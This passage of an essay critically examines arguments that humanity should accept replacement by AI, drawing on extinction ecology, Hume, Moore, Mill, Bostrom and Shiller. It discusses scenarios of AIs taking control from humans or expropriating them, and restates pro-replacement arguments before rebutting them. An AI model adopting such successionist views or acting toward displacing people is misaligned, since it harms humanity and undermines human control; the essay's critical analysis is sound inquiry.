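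Hanson doesn't assume that dominant AIs would kill people. He argues that workers refrain from killing retirees and taking their savings because everyone relies on the same laws and property rights, and anyone who helped to rob one group would have to wonder who was next. He hopes that AIs living under the same laws as humans would leave our property alone for the same reason.

This would offer some protection, but it would fail if AIs could rob humans without feeling less safe. European settlers in North America took land from Native Americans for centuries while largely respecting one another's property. AIs might be able to distinguish between humans and other AIs just as easily.

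### What happened when humans spread

The spread of modern humans is the closest biological precedent for the arrival of a more intelligent competitor, and it was a disaster for large animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived. It presents strong evidence that humans were the main cause and finds little evidence for climate change as a cause. The losses were smallest in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, and close to total in Australia and its neighbouring islands.

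Most of the large animal species that survived also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 living species to estimate how their populations changed, and finds that 91% declined. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by more than 90% over the past 50,000 years.

Dembitzer and colleagues found that body weight predicted extinction in mammals better than brain size did. Survivors had brains 53% larger than those of extinct mammals of similar size when the researchers allowed for differences between orders, but only 14% larger when they allowed for the whole family tree. The heaviest ground sloth in their sample weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the heaviest living member of its order, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. Very large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can wipe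 them out. Small animals suffered very few extinctions, even though those such as mice and sparrows are far less intelligent than humans.

Other hominins, including *Homo floresiensis*, also disappeared around the time modern humans spread. Neanderthals probably died out between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread across Eurasia. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups the proposed explanations into small populations, environmental change, competition and interbreeding, all of which could have contributed. Climate alone is a poor explanation, because *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk about as much twice before, and Neanderthals survived both times.

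Neanderthals' brains were about as large as ours, so nobody can be sure that they lost to a more intelligent species. They also didn't vanish completely. *Human Genetic Research in Wallacea and Sahul* reports that all present-day populations outside Africa have at least 2% Neanderthal ancestry. AIs couldn't absorb us this way, because they have no DNA to mix with ours.

Ecologists have a rule that two species can't coexist for long if they need exactly the same things. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* applies it to the two kinds of human, and notes that competitors can coexist if food supplies and ways of life allow it. Suppose a valley could feed either 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,200 modern humans. If both groups eat the same food, the modern humans can keep multiplying after there is too little left for the Neanderthals, who die out. In the standard model of competition,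 Neanderthals can hold on if:

$$K_N > a K_H$$

Here *K* is the number of each group that the valley could feed if the other group were absent, and *a* is how much one modern human reduces the Neanderthals' food supply, compared with one extra Neanderthal. If *a* is 0.5, the condition holds, because 1,000 is more than 600. If one Neanderthal also reduces the modern humans' food supply half as much as one extra modern human does, the valley ends up with about 530 Neanderthals and 930 modern humans.

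People need food and AIs need electricity, so their needs overlap much less. But even if each AI used only a thousandth of the land and energy that a person needs, people would have too little once there were more than a thousand AIs for every person the Earth could support. The model also assumes that only the AIs' own supplies limit their numbers, whereas laws could limit them much sooner.

About 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are at risk of extinction, but some large animals have recovered even though humans are more powerful than ever. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's beavers have increased more than 160-fold and its wolves about 19-fold, which they attribute to greater human tolerance. A species can therefore survive alongside a more powerful one, but its survival may depend on what the more powerful species wants.

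Unlike mammoths, which had no influence over whether humans evolved or what humans would want, people decide whether to build AI and can try to shape its goals.

### Can societies turn down a useful technology?

Sutton's argument would be much stronger if nobody could resist a technology that gives its users an advantage. But Hanson complained in Quillette that societies have "greatly restrained" nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and he thinks computers advanced faster because people didn't fear them. If he is right, fear can slow a promising technology for decades.

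Human reproductive cloning is a good example of a technology that people have held back from using. Researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and researchers in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Dozens of countries have banned cloning people, although no binding global treaty forbids it. Thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. A single determined scientist could change that, as He Jiankui did with gene editing. He announced the birth of two girls with edited genes in 2018, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

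Cloning is an easy test, however, because a country that clones people gains no obvious military or commercial advantage. Biological weapons were a harder one. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

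AI resembles biological weapons more than cloning, since it offers a military advantage to any country that breaks a ban. It also offers huge profits, which biological weapons never did. But training the most capable models currently takes large data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory because they use so much electricity and so many specialised chips. This could change if researchers learn to train powerful models with much less computing power. A ban on using a model would be harder to enforce than a ban on training one, because anyone with the weights can copy them.

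Governments could also allow AI systems that people can control and forbid the rest. An AI that nobody can control is of little benefit to the country that builds it, so competition gives a well-informed government less reason to break such a ban. But each government might overestimate its ability to stay in control.

Britain has proposed something similar. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what he wants them to agree. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage them. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham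 hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

As of early December 2026 the compact is only a proposal, and countries could sign it without being able to carry it out. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Still, the leader of a major economy is trying to organise the kind of common position Sutton assumes humanity will lack.

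### When people believe they can't stop it

Unlike predictions about eclipses, predictions about people can affect whether they come true. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king in Greek myth whose parents fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

Teslo describes talking to someone who builds AI at a large company. This person expected AI to take control from humanity permanently, though he didn't want it to, and said of superintelligence that "we cannot stop at this point". His own work will help determine whether that is true. One conversation can't show how common his attitude is or whether it changes what people do, but a simple example shows how it could.

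Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. Each company values the outcome at 10 if neither builds it, 8 if it builds alone, 4 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while its rival builds. If *p* is the chance that the rival will build, the average results are:

$$\text{hold back: } 10(1-p) \qquad \text{build: } 8(1-p) + 4p$$

If a company puts *p* at 20%, its expected payoff is 8 from holding back and 7.2 from building, so it should hold back. At 50%, the payoffs are 5 and 6, so it should build. Building becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. Both companies would prefer that nobody built the AI, but if each becomes convinced that the other will build it, both will, and their beliefs will prove correct.

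Reassurance would not be enough if building alone were worth 12 instead of 8. Each company would then do better by building, regardless of what it expected the other to do, and only outside enforcement could stop them.

The atomic bomb shows how a project started because of such a belief can continue after the belief is gone. Many physicists who worked on the bomb feared that Germany would build one first, but the German project never came close. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left the American project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

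Accepting an outcome is sensible if people can't prevent it. People in Tokyo do better to strengthen their buildings than to try to stop earthquakes. Hanson similarly suggests that people prepare for AI by buying a wide range of assets, so that they own part of whatever grows. But people can prepare this way and still try to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, people who own shares in AI companies can still vote for limits on what those companies build.

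## Does evolution give a reason to accept the replacement of humanity?

Step 5 of the successionist argument is that people should approve of replacement, or at least have no moral objection to it, because it is natural, inevitable or an advance. Accepting replacement in this sense goes further than resignation. A patient may accept that an illness will kill her, and stop fighting it, without thinking it good that she is ill.

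Inevitability is the easiest of these reasons to dismiss. Everyone's death is inevitable, but murder is still wrong. The brightening Sun will eventually end complex life on Earth, but nobody thinks this makes ending it now acceptable.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved, without warning or explanation, from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be. A conclusion about what people ought to do doesn't follow logically from premises that only describe the world, so an argument for one needs at least one moral premise.

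Even if life had been growing more intelligent for 500 million years and AI would continue the trend, a successionist would still need a premise such as "people should help long trends to continue" to conclude that people should let AI replace them. That premise is hard to believe. Cave fish have repeatedly lost their eyes, but this gives nobody a reason to blind more fish. If fossils had shown that brains had been shrinking for 500 million years, nobody would conclude that we ought to become less intelligent. People who find the successionist argument attractive usually already believe that intelligence is good, and their conclusion rests on that belief rather than on the trend.

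One of Hume's examples fits AI well. An acorn falls from an oak and grows into a sapling, which eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling destroys what produced it, as does a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that the wrongness of the murder can't lie in that relation, and he traced it to the feelings of the people who judge the act. Whether or not he was right about feelings, "it came from us and then outgrew us" can describe either a harmless event or a terrible one.

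### Moore against Spencer

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made the most famous attempt to connect ethics with evolution. G. E. Moore used him as the main example in "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore complained that Spencer used "more evolved" as if it meant "higher". Spencer argued at length that some kinds of conduct were more evolved than others, then claimed to have shown that they were morally better, without arguing that more evolved conduct is better.

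Moore called this kind of mistake the *naturalistic fallacy*. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether something more evolved is good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but it is a sensible question. *Naturalistic Ethics* makes the same point about health. If "healthy" means "normal", Shakespeare's genius was unhealthy, but it doesn't follow that anyone should have cured him of it.

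Darwin's theory explains why the fittest to survive do so, but it doesn't rank species. Moore pointed out that if the Earth cooled, a species we consider far inferior might outlast us. Anyone who treats survival as proof of superiority has to say that every winner deserved to win. Moore mentioned the belief that European settlers were "higher" than Native Americans and ironically offered as evidence that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." By this standard, either an AI or a virus that wiped out humanity would be superior to us.

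He added that Spencer mostly held a different view, that life is good when it brings more pleasure than pain and that evolution is a guide to getting more pleasure. But more life does not always mean more pleasure. Suppose one world has 1,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a surplus of one unit of pleasure over pain, and another has 100 people with a surplus of 20 units each. The smaller population has twice the total surplus, so someone who cares only about pleasure should prefer it, however evolved the larger one is.

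Moore allowed that a person could judge evolution to have been an improvement on the whole, or find that more evolved creatures happen to have better lives, without committing a fallacy. But that person would need to know what makes a life better before looking at evolution, and would then hardly need evolution as a guide. Moore thought evolution could be more useful for showing what is possible and how to bring it about.

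Many philosophers now think Moore's test proves less than he believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that he did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. Water and H₂O are the same substance, but the concepts are different, so people could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property. But chemists had to discover what water was, and a successionist who says that goodness *is* intelligence, or evolutionary advance, would need comparable evidence. The successionist would also have to explain why a brilliant torturer is not better than a dull one.

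### Huxley's quarrel with nature

Thomas Henry Huxley, who did more than almost anyone to persuade the Victorian public that Darwin was right, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that evolution is a terrible moral example. Evolution produced both cruelty and kindness, so a thief follows nature as closely as a philanthropist does. The struggle for existence rewards creatures that push others aside, whereas morality requires people to restrain themselves and help as many others as possible survive. Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by "combating" nature's workings, which he called the cosmic process, rather than by imitating them.

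Within days of Huxley's lecture, The Spectator objected that evolution is as much at work in moral laws as in "the beak and wing of the falcon". The philosopher John Dewey responded to the lecture in an 1898 article, also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought that a gardener who pulls up weeds is using one part of nature to change another, rather than fighting nature as a whole. Huxley had already granted something similar in a note to the lecture, comparing morality to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the engine and also stops it from running too fast.

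Biologists have since explained how natural selection can favour animals that help their relatives, or that help partners who help them in return. Huxley therefore exaggerated the conflict. But selection also favoured male lions that kill the cubs of the males they drive out, because the mothers can then breed again sooner. Both kinds of behaviour evolved, so people need some other basis for deciding which products of evolution to encourage.

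### What naturalists can offer

*Ethical naturalists* hold that moral facts are part of the natural world. Those who stress human nature have a good answer to anyone who thinks biology has no bearing on value. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that people judge living things by what their kind needs. An oak with weak roots is defective because oaks need strong roots to stand up. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too. Humans depend on cooperation and trust, so someone who can't keep a promise lacks something humans need.

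This seems right in many cases. We are social primates with long childhoods, and a society that ignored this would be a bad place to live. If AIs turned out to have interests, facts about how they worked would similarly affect how we should treat them.

But Foot's approach can't support replacement. She judged an oak by the needs of oaks, so an oak isn't defective for failing to be a pine, and by the same reasoning a human isn't defective for failing to be a computer. Foot also looked at how a species lives rather than how its ancestors had changed, so even a clear trend towards larger brains wouldn't affect her judgement. If anything, her view counts against replacement, because most people care deeply about their children and want their communities to outlast them. A successionist could still say that some other kind of being would have better lives than ours, but Foot's method doesn't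 compare kinds.

### Several meanings of "natural"

Much of the appeal of step 5 comes from the word "natural". John Stuart Mill, in *Nature*, an essay that appeared in 1874, distinguished two main meanings. The word can cover everything that happens according to the laws of nature, including everything people do. Or it can cover only what happens without deliberate human action. Moore discussed two more, "normal" and "necessary for life". The answers for AI depend on which meaning one chooses:

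| Meaning of "natural" | Would AI replacing humanity be natural? | Would preventing it be natural? |
|---|---|---|
| In accordance with the laws of nature | Yes | Yes |
| Without deliberate human action | No, because people build AI | No |
| Normal | No, because it has never happened | Yes, since animals often resist rivals |
| Necessary for life | No | Yes, if AI threatened human survival |

None of these meanings makes replacement natural and prevention unnatural. Mill pointed out that a ship floats by the same laws as a fallen tree. Computer chips and the inspectors who might enforce a treaty against dangerous AI also all obey the laws of physics. If AI is a product of evolution because evolved brains made it, then the treaty would be too.

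Mill also thought it absurd to urge people to obey the laws of nature, because nobody can do anything else. A person crossing a narrow bridge obeys those laws whether she keeps her balance or falls into the river. She needs to know which laws to make use of. This is a problem for Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who ask people to follow the "will of the universe". If they mean a physical law, people follow it whether they speed AI up or ban it. If people can disobey it, it isn't a physical law, and someone has to explain why people should obey it.

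Something also isn't good just because it happens without human help. Mill observed that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another is among "nature's every-day performances".

### Selection could remove what matters

Moore's limited use for evolution, as a guide to what might happen, creates a problem for successionists. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating everything that gives them value. He described two ways this might happen.

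In one scenario, people have copied their minds into computers. They find that they work better when they replace parts of their own thinking with standard modules, such as one bought for mathematics. Those who replace more of themselves outcompete those who replace less. Eventually the economy may consist of highly efficient processes that feel nothing.

In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but no longer enjoy anything. Bostrom suggested that some forms of play, humour, art and love may have evolved as displays, like a peacock's tail, because they are hard-to-fake signs of health and talent. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities with less effort. Minds that only work and copy themselves would then have an advantage over those that spend time on enjoyment.

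The advantage need not be large. Suppose two kinds of AI start out equally common, and the kind that enjoys life makes 1% fewer copies in each cycle. After 1,000 cycles, the joyless kind would be ahead by a factor of:

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{1000} \approx 23{,}000$$

If a cycle took a day, this would take less than three years.

Bostrom did not claim that any of this would happen. Consciousness might be useful, or might come with any sufficiently intelligent mind, and it did evolve in animals. But nobody knows whether what made it evolve in brains applies to computers. Beff Jezos and bayeslord expect conscious AIs to win the competition, and Bostrom's scenarios show how much depends on that unsupported claim. In Hintze's experiments with small language models, abilities decayed when selection didn't reward them.

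Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might require a worldwide authority that could change which kinds of mind succeed, for example by taxing the joyless ones and supporting the rest. He recognised that such a powerful authority would bring its own dangers. Still, his argument gives anyone who values consciousness a reason to control evolution rather than trust it.

### The case for replacement without evolution

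Successionists also have arguments that don't rely on evolution, and some of them are better. The most careful is in the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It does discuss evolution, but as the source of human shortcomings. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, not to be happy. We age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to one another. An artificial creature, Shiller argues, could be wise, kind and permanently healthy from the start.

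Shiller assumes that people will one day be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including the ability to fall in love or enjoy a beautiful theorem. He argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice of our own, even if this changes who those generations are.

That last clause addresses a well-known puzzle. A major policy affects when people meet and have children, so it changes who is born. A cleaner policy usually would not have been better for the people born into a badly polluted world, because they would not have existed under it. Yet most of us think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit. Shiller infers that what matters is how well future people live, whoever they are. If that gives us a reason not to make the future worse, he sees no good reason to deny that it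 also gives us a reason to make it better.

The final step is that artificial beings could get more well-being from the same resources. If each needed a tenth of what a human needs and had a life twice as good, the same planet could support 20 times as much well-being. Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

He rules out force and mass suicide. Humanity would dwindle as people chose to have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have artificial companions. He says this would be "the good and decent thing", but not that people have a duty to do it. If lives need some hardship to be meaningful, he argues, designers could include the right amount, which is unlikely to be exactly what humans have now. He thinks enhancing humans would probably be harder than starting afresh, and enhanced humans would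 still need food and space. As for diversity, he replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

Shiller's argument is strong if one grants his assumptions, but the phrase "comparatively low cost" is a weak point. Many people would find it a very great loss to have no children or grandchildren, and to know that soon nobody would speak their language, practise their religion or live in their town. Even a comfortable extinction would cause these losses. Shiller shows that benefits to future beings must count for something, but he doesn't show that they outweigh these losses. Many philosophers think we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but much weaker reasons, or none, to create happy ones.

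### Consent

Shiller rejects the use of force, and without force the replacement of humanity would probably never be complete. If 99% of people chose to have no more children and the remaining 1% kept having them, that 1% would still number about 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. Humanity would die out only if almost everyone agreed to stop, generation after generation.

If an AI company built something able to displace everyone, it would be doing something Shiller says his argument does not justify. People now alive have a right not to be killed or robbed of their livelihoods, even when someone better off could use their resources. Similarly, surgeons may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs, even though five lives contain more well-being than one. Someone who thinks only total well-being matters could reject both judgements, but that view is much less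 popular than Shiller's.

### The flame of consciousness

Dan Faggella argues that humanity is a torch and that AI might carry the flame of consciousness further. His case appeals to something larger than the comfort of one planet. If consciousness is as rare as he fears, almost all of the universe has no value, and a species that can barely leave its own planet may be poorly suited to protect the part that does. AIs could live where we can't and might have experiences as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a worm's. Vox reports that at his symposium he contrasted such "cosmic questions" with a morality tied "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

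Even if he is right about the value of spreading consciousness, it doesn't follow that humans must be replaced. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used the rest could leave us the whole planet and give up almost none of that light. This also limits Shiller's argument about resources, which considers only what the Earth can support.

The larger problem is that nobody knows whether AIs can be conscious. Shiller argues that if artificial neurons can do everything real ones do, there is considerable reason to think that a mind made from them would have experiences. But according to some theories, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so a program on an ordinary computer might feel nothing however cleverly it behaved. Descriptions of feelings by today's language models can't settle the matter, because the models learned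 from text written by people who have feelings. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that we might never know.

If people can find out, it makes sense to wait. Take the earlier figure of 20 times as much well-being, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the AIs are conscious. Count a century of human life as 1, and consider the next 1,000 centuries. Keeping humans throughout is worth 1,000. The other choices are worth, on average:

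$$\text{replace humans now: } 0.1 \times 20 \times 1000 = 2000$$

$$\text{wait a century, find out, then choose: } 1 + 999 \times (0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1) \approx 2900$$

Replacing humans at once looks better than keeping them, but waiting a century is better still because it avoids a 90% chance of a universe without experience. A risk of about 31% that a catastrophe during that century would destroy both humans and the chance to build AIs would cancel this advantage. If nobody can ever find out whether AIs have experience, replacing humans permanently risks a universe without it, and humans and AIs living side by side would avoid that risk.

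Bostrom's scenarios make accepting replacement riskier. Even if we correctly judged the first AIs to be conscious, their successors might not be, and consciousness could later die out.

### Speciesism and loyalty

Larry Page's complaint that Elon Musk was a speciesist has a serious argument behind it. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in the 1970s, when he argued that a creature's suffering matters equally whatever its species. Someone who ignored a conscious AI's suffering merely because it was made of silicon would be making the same mistake as racists, who give less weight to other people's interests because of a morally unimportant difference. Shiller likewise compares our attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own race or sex.

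This is a good argument for treating conscious AIs well, but not for handing the world to them. Singer used it to protect animals from people, and he never suggested that people should die out to make room for other animals. Equal consideration also applies to the interests of eight billion people, and ignoring those interests because AIs were more intelligent would also be a prejudice.

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and defended a degree of loyalty to humanity. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined well-informed and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Some humans might be persuaded and help them. Williams thought the only question left to ask such people would be "Which side are you on?", much as Musk reportedly asked Page. He thought the universe has no point of view from which humans or anything else could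 be important, so people can only start from what matters to them.

Vox makes a similar argument, that value is "always value to someone", and humans are valuable to humans. A successionist can fairly answer that a conscious AI would also be someone. But then its interests and ours would both count, and no standard independent of everyone's interests would make ours stop counting.

Singer replied to Williams that people also ask which side you are on in wars and racial conflicts, often to silence doubters. He was right that people can use loyalty to excuse terrible things. Loyalty to humanity would not justify torturing conscious AIs for fun, for example. But harming outsiders is different from refusing to give up one's own life and home for their benefit. Most people who condemn racism would still say that an ethnic group may resist elimination, even if its land could support a larger and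 happier population.

Loyalty to humanity doesn't require keeping people exactly as they are. Vox criticises Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human", arguing that humans have always been changing and that farming, for example, altered the shape of our jaws. That is true, but jaws shrank gradually in people's own descendants, and this change didn't require anyone to be replaced.

### Children and heirs

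Richard Sutton and Robin Hanson both compare AIs to children. At its best, the comparison appeals to the generosity of good parents, who don't demand that their children share all their opinions or remain less capable than they are. Such parents expect to grow old and die, and are glad that someone will continue after them. People who would be horrified by a hostile takeover might feel differently about heirs they had brought up and admired.

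In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher adds that such heirs could make our lives more meaningful. He appeals to the *collective afterlife*, the human-like lives that continue after our deaths. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had argued that much of what we do depends on it. If people learned that everyone else would die 30 days after they did, many would see less point in looking for a cure for cancer or writing a history book. Danaher thinks artificial offspring could help provide that continuation.

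If he is right, we have a reason to create them, but not a reason to disappear. Children usually outlive their parents without pushing them aside, and killing their parents to take their place sooner would be murder. Having descendants is different from being displaced, even when the displacer is one's own offspring, like the sapling in Hume's example that destroys its parent oak.

People also have human children, and most parents probably want the future to go to them. Those children would lose their place in it if AIs took over, so parents who had to choose could reasonably prefer the children they already have. Comparing AIs to children even supports caution, since parents spend nearly two decades raising children before society lets them vote, while companies would have to build an AI before anyone knew what kind of successor it was.

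### Why the idea spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, traces the idea's appeal to the discomfort of people who build AI. Kulveit explains this in evolutionary terms, treating ideas as *memes*, Dawkins's word for units of culture that spread by copying.

Kulveit thinks the discomfort has several sources besides the harm that AI might do. Developers may be sad that machines will surpass them at things they value, or find human extinction too frightening to think about. They also want to be on the winning side of history. And they have learned that new technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with the warnings about AI. Successionism resolves all of this by presenting the feared outcome as an achievement.

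Kulveit thinks the ideas behind accepting humanity's replacement were already present in culture. Some people stress how cruel or destructive humans are, others say that moral concern has always expanded and should now include machines, and many ideologies have claimed to know where history is going. He adds that chatbots may spread milder versions of the view, because people tend to sympathize with a chatbot that seems conscious and talks about partnership with humans.

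He offers no survey or experiment to show how often his account is true, and he puts his objections to successionism itself in a separate appendix. He is right to separate them, because people can believe a correct theory for reasons unrelated to its truth. A chemist, for example, might believe a theory because it won her a prize. One could tell an equally neat story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret.

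How people came to hold a belief can affect how much weight to give their support for it. If AI developers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was right, its popularity among them is no evidence that it is right, though their arguments for it still need answers.

Shiller makes the opposite move when he says that reluctance to accept his conclusion is understandable "from creatures attached to their own existence". Natural selection very probably gave us that attachment, but it also gave us our dislike of pain and our pleasure in love and friendship, on which his picture of a better life depends. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit these too, and he would have no better life to recommend.
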